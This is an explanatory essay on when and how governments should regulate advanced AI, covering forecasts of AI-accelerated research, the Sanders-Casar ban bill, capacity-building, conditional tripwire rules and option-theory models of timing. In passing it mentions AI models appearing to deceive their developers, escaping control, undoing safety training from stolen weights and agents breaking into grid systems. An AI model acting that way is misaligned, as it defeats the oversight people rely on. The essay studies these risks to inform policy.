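The group's main new evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese article on the forecast, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR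 guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The public report omits the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The forecasts have also changed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Under his version of their model, the speed-up that the group inferred three months later had less than a 4% chance of happening. A forecast that can change this quickly is a poor basis for setting a date in a statute. But the latest error was to underestimate the speed of progress, so it gives legislators no reason to assume they have plenty of time.

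### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that beats humans at most cognitive tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also immediately pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

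People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors justify these penalties partly by arguing that milder commitments have failed. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, but Sanders's office says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, although Fortune considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

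Even some people who fear AI think the Sanders-Casar bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and could accept a pause lasting years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country.

Its definitions could also catch the wrong systems. The bill lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Legislators would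 still have to define recursive self-improvement, which the original bill does not do.

The 10²⁵ threshold raises a similar difficulty. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules, because a company that registers a harmless model by mistake loses only some time on paperwork. For substantive rules, they want careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adjust. The bill would use the threshold for a substantive rule, since it would stop work altogether.

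The end of the pause depends on the department's readiness, regardless of what researchers have learned about the danger by then. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who favoured it could appoint people quickly and approve lax rules. Sanders's earlier bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) has the same weakness, since it would halt data centre construction until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI.

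Winter and Bullock use the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to show how quickly an anticipatory law can fail. Congress passed it to regulate home taping, but personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. They add that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, so a mistaken rule may last long after everyone recognises the mistake.

### Whether mistakes of restraint are easier to correct

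Supporters of early rules reply that a country can lift an unnecessary pause but cannot reverse a catastrophe. Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers a way to quantify this comparison. It describes a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and safety research. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which AI developed at full speed has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control over 18 months. If the company instead does safety research before developing stronger AI, the chance can fall to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

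The 75% is a judgement by forecasters, and few sceptics would accept it, but the reply can hold at much lower figures. Suppose the real chance of catastrophe is 1% and a delay with the same downside removes nine-tenths of it. The delay is then worthwhile for anyone who considers the catastrophe more than about 14 times as bad as losing five years of AI services (0.13 ÷ 0.009). Someone who thinks the catastrophe could kill everybody would easily agree that it is that bad.

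A delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling of roughly 1% and to finish development no more than a year late. In the model, safety research has to cut the danger of the final system by a factor of 57. At the assumed productivity, this takes about 17 of the 30 months available, using all the company's computing power. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. The regulator must then accept more danger or a longer delay, and a longer delay may let a rival country take the lead.

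Too much restraint can also do permanent harm. Repealing a rule that held back nuclear power would not bring back people who died from polluted air, and a patient may die before a delayed treatment arrives. A better argument for early rules is that the harms differ in scale. When restraint harms some people permanently, everyone else can still notice the error and change the law, but after a loss of human control there might be nobody able to correct anything.

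### What would change each side's mind

Casado's test implies that advocates of waiting should reconsider if researchers show that AI poses a serious danger beyond those of existing computer systems. Rinehart's argument would weaken if existing law failed in practice, for example if the FTC investigated a serious AI accident and could not get the company's records, or if courts had no effective remedy. It would weaken further if companies kept taking weeks to notice that their systems had escaped control. A government could observe any of these things without a catastrophe, but it would need some reporting rules to do so reliably.

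Even a clear test can be disputed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report, published the same week, as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Because the threshold also counts expected progress, a sceptic could reasonably ask for a test that depends only on observed progress.

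Advocates of binding early should become less worried if AI's contribution to research stops growing, or if safety research proves productive enough to keep up. In an online discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update*, one of the AI Futures forecasters said their forecast dates could change in response to studies of how much AI speeds up programmers and tests on coding tasks that take people weeks, months or years.

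The November forecast also has a deadline, so it can be tested. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a fast view, on which a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a slow view, on which the chance is 10%. If none arrives by then, that person's confidence in the fast view should fall from 50% to 25% under Bayes' rule. If one does arrive, it should rise to about 88%, but a government that had waited for the answer might then have very little time to act on it.

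## The case for building capacity and conditional rules

A government that expects to learn late can prepare to act in the meantime. Under this strategy, which Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call radical optionality, governments prepare now and hold back most substantive rules.

Winter and Bullock ask readers to accept four assumptions:

- Developers may really build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
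- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to manage either.
- It will have military as well as civilian uses, so some government oversight is inevitable.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock do not try to prove that transformative AI could arrive so soon, and some people who consider this possible still want governments to wait. In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (80,000 Hours, 2025), Ball, a former White House staffer, says some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. He would not regulate it yet, because democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". But a government can react well only if it employs people who understand what has happened. Winter and Bullock point out that Ball's plan for private regulators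 relies on a competent public office to oversee them.

### Information, staff and security

Winter and Bullock would start with rules that require companies to disclose information. Transparency rules make companies publish facts about their models, so that outside researchers can check them. Reporting rules make companies send information to a government agency, so their reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for AI companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

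The federal government has since moved further from mandatory reporting. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. Görgen (2026) explains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports. Winter and Bullock want independent auditors to check both a company's safety plan and whether the company follows it.

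Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning. California's SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risks only when they come from staff whose jobs involve managing those risks, so Winter and Bullock support a broader federal bill.

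Governments need experts to use this information. Winter and Bullock propose hiring more of them than today's rules require and creating a reserve of private-sector specialists whom officials could call on in an emergency. Bullock (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss what a well-funded American institute would do, including testing models, setting standards and helping to write security requirements for government suppliers. Security matters to this strategy because a developer can't hold back a dangerous model once someone has stolen it.

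Winter and Bullock also oppose broad federal preemption of state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so Congress might never pass a replacement and would be unlikely to reverse a mistaken preemption.

### Whether a 95% chance of waste is acceptable

The "radical" part is the spending. According to the published wording, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 456*, governments should spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting its funding, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

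For that to be literally true, a success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost (0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000). A successful $100 million testing programme would need to produce $2 trillion in benefits. It conceivably could by preventing a catastrophe, but Winter and Bullock require only "some positive impact", which could be far smaller. The programme would break even if a success were worth $2 billion, which is much more plausible.

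The calculation also ignores the harm a measure might do. Suppose a reporting scheme has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of letting thieves steal the developers' secrets. If the theft would do five times as much harm as success would do good, the scheme has no net expected benefit, even if it costs nothing to run. Winter and Bullock limit their claim to measures that are likely to do more good than harm, so officials would still have to judge whether each measure meets that condition, even if they cared little about its price.

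A shortage of experts and legislative time may constrain governments more than a shortage of money. Private companies can offer AI experts many times a government salary, and a larger budget does not give a legislature more days to debate bills.

### What the portfolio strategy would add

Under radical optionality, as under the portfolio strategy, governments favour measures that cost little and would be useful in many different futures, and they accept that many will fail. But radical optionality gives them less practice with substantive rules. Suppose officials are worried about AI agents that move money between bank accounts. A government using the portfolio strategy might run a one-year licensing pilot. One following Winter and Bullock would hire people who understand the agents and collect reports about them, but not require licences. It would learn a lot about the agents but very little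 about licensing, such as how long reviews take or whether fraud moves to unlicensed firms.

The portfolio strategy needs much of the same capacity, however. A regulator with no engineers would struggle to tell whether the pilot failed because licensing was a bad idea or because officials ran it badly. Building capacity first would make later pruning more reliable but would delay the trials.

Winter and Bullock accept that most of the measures they propose would become redundant if AI progress stalled, but they set no dates for reviewing them. An agency that had hired hundreds of specialists would then have good reason to expand into other areas of regulation to keep them employed.

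### How a conditional rule works

A government can write a substantive rule in advance without imposing it yet. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a way to prepare for AI's risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Under such a commitment, a developer must have specified safeguards in place if its model has a specified dangerous capability.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve this kind of advance planning. His example, which the AI publication Transformer also discusses, is a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Training such a model to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough, Karnofsky warns, because anyone who obtained its weights might be able to undo the training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI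 Safety Policies* describes a similar approach in leading developers' own safety frameworks. Developers test for dangerous capabilities and promise tighter security and deployment controls as a model approaches them.

A complete conditional rule needs a trigger, a test that detects it, a prepared response, and someone obliged to act. Suppose, for example, that a government fears AI agents will break into the control systems of electricity companies.

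The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Officials think the danger would become intolerable once a model working alone could break into six out of ten realistic copies of electricity companies' systems. They expect the number of copies a model can break into to double every six months, and the companies need six months to fix their weaknesses. The government therefore sets the trigger at three out of ten.

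A public institute runs the test on every leading model before release and every three months afterwards. The result depends partly on luck. If a model has a 30% chance of breaking into each system, and the attempts are independent, it will reach three successes in only about 62% of tests. The institute could run two sets of ten and act if either produced three successes, which would catch this model about 85% of the time. But a much weaker model, with a 10% chance per system, would then cause a false alarm about 14% of the time instead of 7%.

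The response is prepared in advance. The developer must guard the model's weights closely and offer the model only to approved customers. Electricity companies get access first so they can find and repair their own weaknesses. The restriction ends when the model breaks into fewer than three of ten repaired systems.

Finally, the law specifies who must act. The head of the institute has five days to publish the result. The restriction starts automatically on the tenth day unless the energy minister cancels it and gives parliament written reasons. If the law only permitted the government to respond, officials could all read the same alarming result and wait for someone else to act.

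*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models have now met or nearly met the conditions people might have set in 2020 for a pause, such as an AI appearing to deceive its developers. It argues that companies should pause as if they had made the commitment. Sceptics could answer that people in 2020 would have chosen poor triggers, since they had never seen the systems they were trying to describe. Either way, a non-binding condition is easy to reinterpret once a model meets it.

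Conditional rules also cover only the dangers someone thought to list. A model could pass every test on electricity systems and still be very good at manipulating financial markets. Karnofsky (2024) recommends releasing risk-management measures early and revising them repeatedly, which brings conditional rules close to the portfolio strategy. Governments could publish rough triggers now, try the tests, and discard those that prove useless.

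### Who should define the systems a law covers

A trigger can fail before anyone runs the test if the law's definitions exclude the dangerous system. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes other development costs, but Winter and Bullock think it made the bill's threshold more or less obsolete.

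Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update such definitions, because changing a number in a statute requires a new bill. Earlier versions of SB 1047 gave an agency this power. They think legislators probably added the cost threshold to assure startups that the law would apply only to very large businesses. A fixed number serves that purpose, because a startup has little protection if an agency can later decide to include it.

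A legislature could compromise by letting the agency move the threshold within fixed limits. If the agency could set it as low as $20 million without a new vote, startups would know which models the rule might cover. But this rule could still have missed a model that cost $6 million, which an agency with no lower limit could have covered.

Delegation also helps only with the parts of a definition that legislators leave open. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators considerable freedom to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but it applies the rules for general-purpose models to the models rather than to the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one that must meet all the requirements. Regulators cannot resolve this by applying the rules to companies instead.

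### Preparing the rest of society

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want governments to prepare, but they have a different picture of how AI will change the world. Although they consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. For example, if AI finds promising drugs more quickly, patients must still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues would look for ways to speed up the trials, perhaps by testing drugs in computer simulations.

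Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they reject treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to depend on making every model safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands. They favour many defences at once and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In the electricity example, their argument would support repairing the control systems even if no model had reached the trigger. The repairs would also protect against a stolen model, a foreign one or a human hacker.

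*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability, ability to cope and ability to adapt. The same model might be much more dangerous in a country whose hospitals cannot operate without their computers than in one whose hospitals regularly practise working without them.

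Resilience would be valuable on either picture of AI, but it is a less complete answer if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, because hospitals and electricity companies might have no time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If later agents' papers passed review, the case for controlling the most advanced models directly would be stronger.

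### Whether governments would misuse the capacity

Critics of radical optionality worry that officials given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their main measures, such as reporting, testing and hiring, are not heavy powers that are easy to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Clark, who works at Anthropic, supports all their recommendations but doubts this reply. Clark expects that a sufficiently motivated government could turn a modest power into a much more forceful one than its drafters imagined.

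The reply is convincing for hiring but less so for reporting, because an agency could demand so much information that a company had to delay its product. It does not cover conditional rules, which Winter and Bullock leave off their list of harmless measures. A conditional rule is a substantive power that the government has already approved and can use as soon as someone declares that the trigger has occurred.

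Keeping governments weak is also risky for AI companies. Bullock argues that if the public suddenly demands action, companies may prefer a regulator that can respond competently and precisely.

Flexible powers can also reduce democratic control. An agency can update a rule faster if it skips public consultation, but people affected by the rule then lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock accept that governments must balance flexibility against democratic control, but argue that an unprepared government might do something far less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a secret emergency project. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, decide how fast frontier AI should advance. The assembly could choose triggers in advance, when its members had time to hear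 evidence, and leave the tests to specialists.

The risk that a government will use AI to entrench itself is harder to address. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of this risk, and they suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government punished the company for its position in a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

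That example weakens their earlier reply that White House oversight is a safeguard against overzealous agencies, because it offers no protection when the White House is behind the abuse. One reader of Bullock's article responded that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 had ended the FTC's political independence and let the president dismiss its members at will. Expert staff are a weaker check on a president who can dismiss the people they report to.

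### When to use the capacity

Even a capable and trustworthy government would have to decide when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock want it to act if it becomes clear that rules are needed against an intolerable risk to public safety or national security. They do not specify what evidence would make this clear or who would decide. They recommend conditional rules but propose no specific triggers, and Bullock admits that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough.

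Two governments could therefore follow Winter and Bullock's advice and do opposite things. After METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, one might have limited AI-run research while the other ordered another study. Winter and Bullock could fairly answer that choosing a precise trigger too early would be one more guess about an unfamiliar technology. But without any trigger or deadline, a government could keep preparing until it was too late to act.

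A legislature could set a procedure for deciding when substantive rules are needed without settling in advance whether they are. It might require the agency to announce every six months whether the evidence justified such rules and which findings would change its conclusion. If one of those findings appeared, the agency would have to propose a rule within 60 days or explain to the legislature why it had not.

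## What option theory says about acting now or later

An agency that must announce every six months whether the evidence justifies a rule needs a way to compare regulating now with looking again in six months. Option theory, which comes from economics, deals with choices like this, where people cannot undo part of what they decide but expect to know more later. Rinehart uses it to argue that regulators often do best to wait, but it can also support acting early. Which it supports depends on whether a government would be unable to undo the cost of a rule or the harm that the rule would have prevented.

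### The value of learning before choosing

Quasi-option value is the value of the information a government may gain by delaying an irreversible decision, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to undo and the government will learn something by waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the basic idea in 1974.

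In the OECD's example, a government can preserve a forest or permanently clear it for farmland. The government knows what the farmland would produce but not what the forest is worth. If it preserves the forest for now, clearing it later yields 140 in total. Keeping the forest instead yields 320 if it proves valuable but only 60 if it proves less valuable.

Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. A government that had to choose permanently now would value preservation at 190, the average of 320 and 60. One that could wait and then pick the better course would get either 320 or 140, which averages 230. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government would clear the forest immediately if doing so were worth more than 190. A government that counts the option to wait should require more than 230.

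Applied to AI, the example supports waiting to pass a rule if the rule would be irreversible, but it supports passing a rule now to slow AI down if the spread of AI would be irreversible.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) analyses both kinds of irreversibility together. When a rule makes power stations install scrubbers, the money they spend is a sunk cost, which is a reason to delay the rule. But pollution can also last for generations or destroy an ecosystem. In that case there is also a reason to act early, because an early rule prevents damage that no later rule could repair, which Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit".

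Ordinary cost-benefit analysis usually treats a rule as a now-or-never choice and so leaves out both effects. It overvalues rules with large sunk costs and undervalues rules that prevent permanent damage.

An AI rule's sunk costs include products that companies abandon, sometimes before the rule passes. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research showing that medical implant patenting fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. A government that circulates dozens of draft AI rules could similarly deter products it never ends up regulating, and withdrawing the drafts would not bring those products back.

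Neither effect is always stronger. Pindyck describes a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which a pollutant never disappears. If a rule has no sunk cost, the prospect of learning quickly is a reason to pollute less now. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can favor either acting now or waiting.

### A two-period example

Suppose a government is considering a rule on AI agents that costs 10 upfront. There is an even chance that the agents do serious harm. If they do, the rule is worth 30 in the second period, plus D for the harm it prevents in the first. If they are harmless, the rule is worth nothing. By the second period, everyone knows whether the agents are harmful.

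If the government acts now, it can expect ½ × (30 + D) − 10, or 5 + D/2. If it waits, it adopts the rule only if the agents prove harmful, so it can expect ½ × (30 − 10), or 10. Acting now is better when D is greater than 10.

The 30 doesn't affect this result, because the government gets that benefit whether it acts now or later. Even enormous future benefits are therefore no reason to hurry if a later rule would secure them just as well. Anyone arguing for an early binding rule has to show that a lot of harm could happen in the meantime, for example if people lost control of AI before the second period.

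Reversibility makes early action more attractive. Suppose that repealing a useless rule recovers a share r of its cost, for example because companies can sell or reuse their testing equipment. Acting now is then worth 5 + D/2 + 5r, which is better than waiting when D exceeds 10(1 − r). If the government repeals useless rules only half the time, r is in effect halved.

| Share of the cost that repeal recovers | D needed if the government always repeals a useless rule | D needed if it repeals half the time |
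| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 6 |
| All | 0 | 5 |

If repeal is unreliable, the harm needed to justify acting early triples for a rule that is 80% recoverable. Real governments may do worse, since a useless rule usually keeps costing money while it stays in force. How often governments repeal such rules is an empirical question that can't be answered with a model.

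The choice also depends on p, the chance of serious harm. If the rule costs c, acting early is better when D is greater than c(1 − r)(1 − p)/p. With even odds, D has to exceed only the unrecoverable part of the cost. With a 10% chance, which is what each measure in the earlier ten-measure portfolio had of mattering, D has to exceed nine times that part. At those odds, for a measure that costs 1 and is 80% recoverable, D has to exceed 1.8 if the government reliably repeals failures, and 5.4 if it repeals half of them.

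So far the example has favoured waiting, because it assumes that the government always learns the truth and can always act on it. Suppose instead that nothing is recoverable and that the government has only an even chance of learning the truth by the second period. If it learns nothing, it adopts the rule anyway and can expect 5. Waiting is then worth 7.5, and acting early is better once D exceeds 5. If the government always learns the truth but has only an even chance of getting a rule through the legislature later, waiting is worth 5, and any harm in the meantime makes acting early better.

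Some rules, such as a duty to report accidents, also produce the evidence. If adopting the rule is the only way the government can find out whether the agents are harmful, waiting is again worth 5, and acting early is better whenever D or r is above zero. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for early reporting rules, but it doesn't support early bans, which can prevent people from finding out whether the banned product was dangerous.

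### Two meanings of "option value"

Economists use similar names for two different quantities, and confusing them can lead a government to the wrong decision. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry from the option value that Dixit and Pindyck popularized in research on business investment. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to postpone, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is how much that person gains from being able to postpone at all.

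In the AI-agent rule example, with nothing recoverable and D equal to 6, acting now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 10. A government that postponed the rule but learned nothing would still adopt it later, with an expected value of 5. The quasi-option value is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 10 − 8 = 2.

An official who compared the 8 from acting now with the quasi-option value of 5 would adopt the rule immediately and end up 2 worse off than by waiting. Traeger shows that the comparison must also include a "simple option value", the value of being able to adopt the rule later even without learning anything. Here that is also 5, so waiting is worth 10 in total and is the better choice.

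The opposite mistake is to conclude that a government should wait because it would learn something useful by waiting. If D were 12, acting now would be worth 11, and the government should act, even though the quasi-option value would still be 5.

### How far uncertainty raises the threshold

In the two-period example, all the uncertainty disappears at once. In Pindyck's main model, information keeps arriving but never settles the matter. The government watches θ, the yearly social cost of each ton of accumulated pollution, which drifts and jumps about at random. It should adopt a rule that ends the emissions when θ reaches the threshold

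θ* = [g/(g − 1)] × k(i − α)(i + δ − α)/β.

Here k is the cost of permanently eliminating one ton of yearly emissions, i is the discount rate, α is the average yearly growth of θ, δ is the rate at which the accumulated pollution disappears, and β is the share of new emissions that adds to it. Everything after the multiplication sign is the threshold that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give. The multiplier g/(g − 1) adjusts it for uncertainty, with

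g = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2i/σ²],

where σ is the volatility of θ, roughly the size of a typical yearly change in percentage terms.

With no drift, a discount rate of 4% and volatility of 20%, g is ½ + √(¼ + 2), or 2. The multiplier is also 2, so the problem must look twice as bad as an ordinary analysis would require before the government acts. At 40% volatility, g falls to about 1.37 and the multiplier rises to about 3.7.

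Pindyck applies this to a source of pollution that emits 300,000 tons a year and that society can shut off for $2 billion. An ordinary analysis would recommend shutting it off once the damage reaches $16 per ton. Accounting for uncertainty about future damage raises that threshold to $32 at 20% volatility and almost $60 at 40%. Suppose the damage is now $20 per ton and volatility is 20%. Shutting off the source immediately would bring a net gain of $500 million, but the option to do it later is worth about $780 million, so the government should wait.

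Permanent damage lowers the threshold. In Pindyck's example, 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. If none did, the threshold at 20% volatility would fall from $32 to about $21. That would still be double the threshold without uncertainty, and in Pindyck's models more uncertainty always means more delay. He explains that adopting the rule commits society to its whole future cost, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution.

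That reasoning suits pollution better than AI. If a government acts a month late on carbon dioxide, the delay adds one more month of emissions. But during a month's delay on AI, a developer might publish a dangerous model's weights, and all of the permanent damage may follow from that one event. The multipliers of 2 and 3.7 therefore should not be applied to AI, though they do show that option value can be large enough to reverse a decision.

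Pindyck's results also show why making measures small is not enough. He considers a government that cuts emissions gradually, deciding on each further cut as it learns more. The same multiplier applies to every cut because the cost of each is sunk. Splitting a large AI rule into ten small ones would not remove the reason to delay unless the government could recover what the small ones cost. Pindyck thinks environmental policies often commit society to future costs, but he accepts that treating all costs as sunk "may be extreme". If repeal recovered all costs and θ had no drift, the multiplier would be 1 and uncertainty would be no reason to wait.

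Portfolio theory, also borrowed from finance, seems to lead to the opposite advice. Turk (2022), in *A Portfolio Approach to Policymaking Uncertainty*, also treats rules as costly investments with uncertain returns, but concludes that uncertainty calls for more rules. An investor who cannot tell which share will do best buys many, and Turk thinks lawmakers should likewise apply several overlapping rules to one problem, as they do for road accidents, banking crises and climate change.

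Turk and Pindyck mostly answer different questions. Diversification is a good reason to prefer several modest rules to one ambitious rule once a government has decided to act, but it does not help the government decide whether to act this year or next. Turk's argument also depends on the rules working alongside one another, whereas under the portfolio strategy governments would drop most of theirs. And Turk accepts that nobody can compute the best set of rules with the statistical models analysts use for shares.

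### When adopting AI is the irreversible step

In Pindyck's model, waiting means postponing a rule. Several economists have since modelled AI with waiting defined as postponing use of the technology, and in their models a rule makes companies wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, for example by spreading disinformation or making cyberattacks easier. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely.

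The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually. The industries where misuse would do the least damage adopt it first, and adoption usually speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. In the illustrative calculation, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back afterwards, and damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years.

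Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when output is growing quickly, a short delay gives up little compared with the huge benefits still to come. This holds only if the damage after a disaster would exceed the benefits; otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

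The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on assumptions, so they are not forecasts of how long AI adoption ought to take. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser harms. They also assumed that a disaster, if one is coming, would arrive after 20 years on average. That assumption determines how quickly people learn about the risk. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%. If a disaster would instead arrive after two years on average, their formula gives full adoption in about 12 years for the slower-growing technology and 13 for the faster one.

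In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this, but the government would need to know how much harm AI could do in each. With less precise knowledge, it could still improve matters by delaying adoption in the industries where AI could do the most harm, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

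### Learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger of a technology over time, even if nobody uses it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms become known only when people use AI, and wider use makes them easier to spot.

The difference can reverse the advice. Suppose that using AI is worth 1 in each of two periods, that harmful AI does damage of 4 in each, and that the regulator values both periods equally. If the regulator expects to learn nothing, it should allow AI only when the chance of harm is below 25%. But if full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and the regulator could then ban AI, Gans's reasoning supports allowing it whenever the chance is below 40%. At 30%, for example, the first period brings an average loss of 0.2, but the 70% chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in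 the second period adds 0.7, so the trial is worth 0.5 on average.

When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder. With the same figures and a 20% chance of harm, a regulator that expected to learn nothing would allow every use of AI immediately, but one that expected to learn from use should allow only two-thirds at first, because it can hold back the rest if harm appears. At a 28% chance of harm, a regulator that could not learn would allow nothing, while one that could learn should allow about 43% of uses as a trial.

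Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and Gans notes that governments already screen drugs and building materials before they are sold. AI is harder to test where its effects depend on how people respond. A school trial might show within weeks that chatbots make essays harder to grade, but take years to show whether students learn more from personal tutoring. If regulators required approval before such products were released, they might delay useful ones without learning what they needed to know.

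Gans's argument for faster adoption holds only if people can survive the harm and respond to it. If the first clear sign of danger were an irreversible loss of control, nobody could use what they had learned from adoption. For that kind of danger, laboratory tests and simulations are worth having even when they are much less informative than real use.

Preparation can also replace some of this learning. When harms come to light only through use, and that use can be reversed, a regulator can speed up adoption to find out how dangerous AI is. Gans finds that the regulator gains less from doing this if it has already reduced the potential damage, perhaps by strengthening computer security. This is another argument for the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

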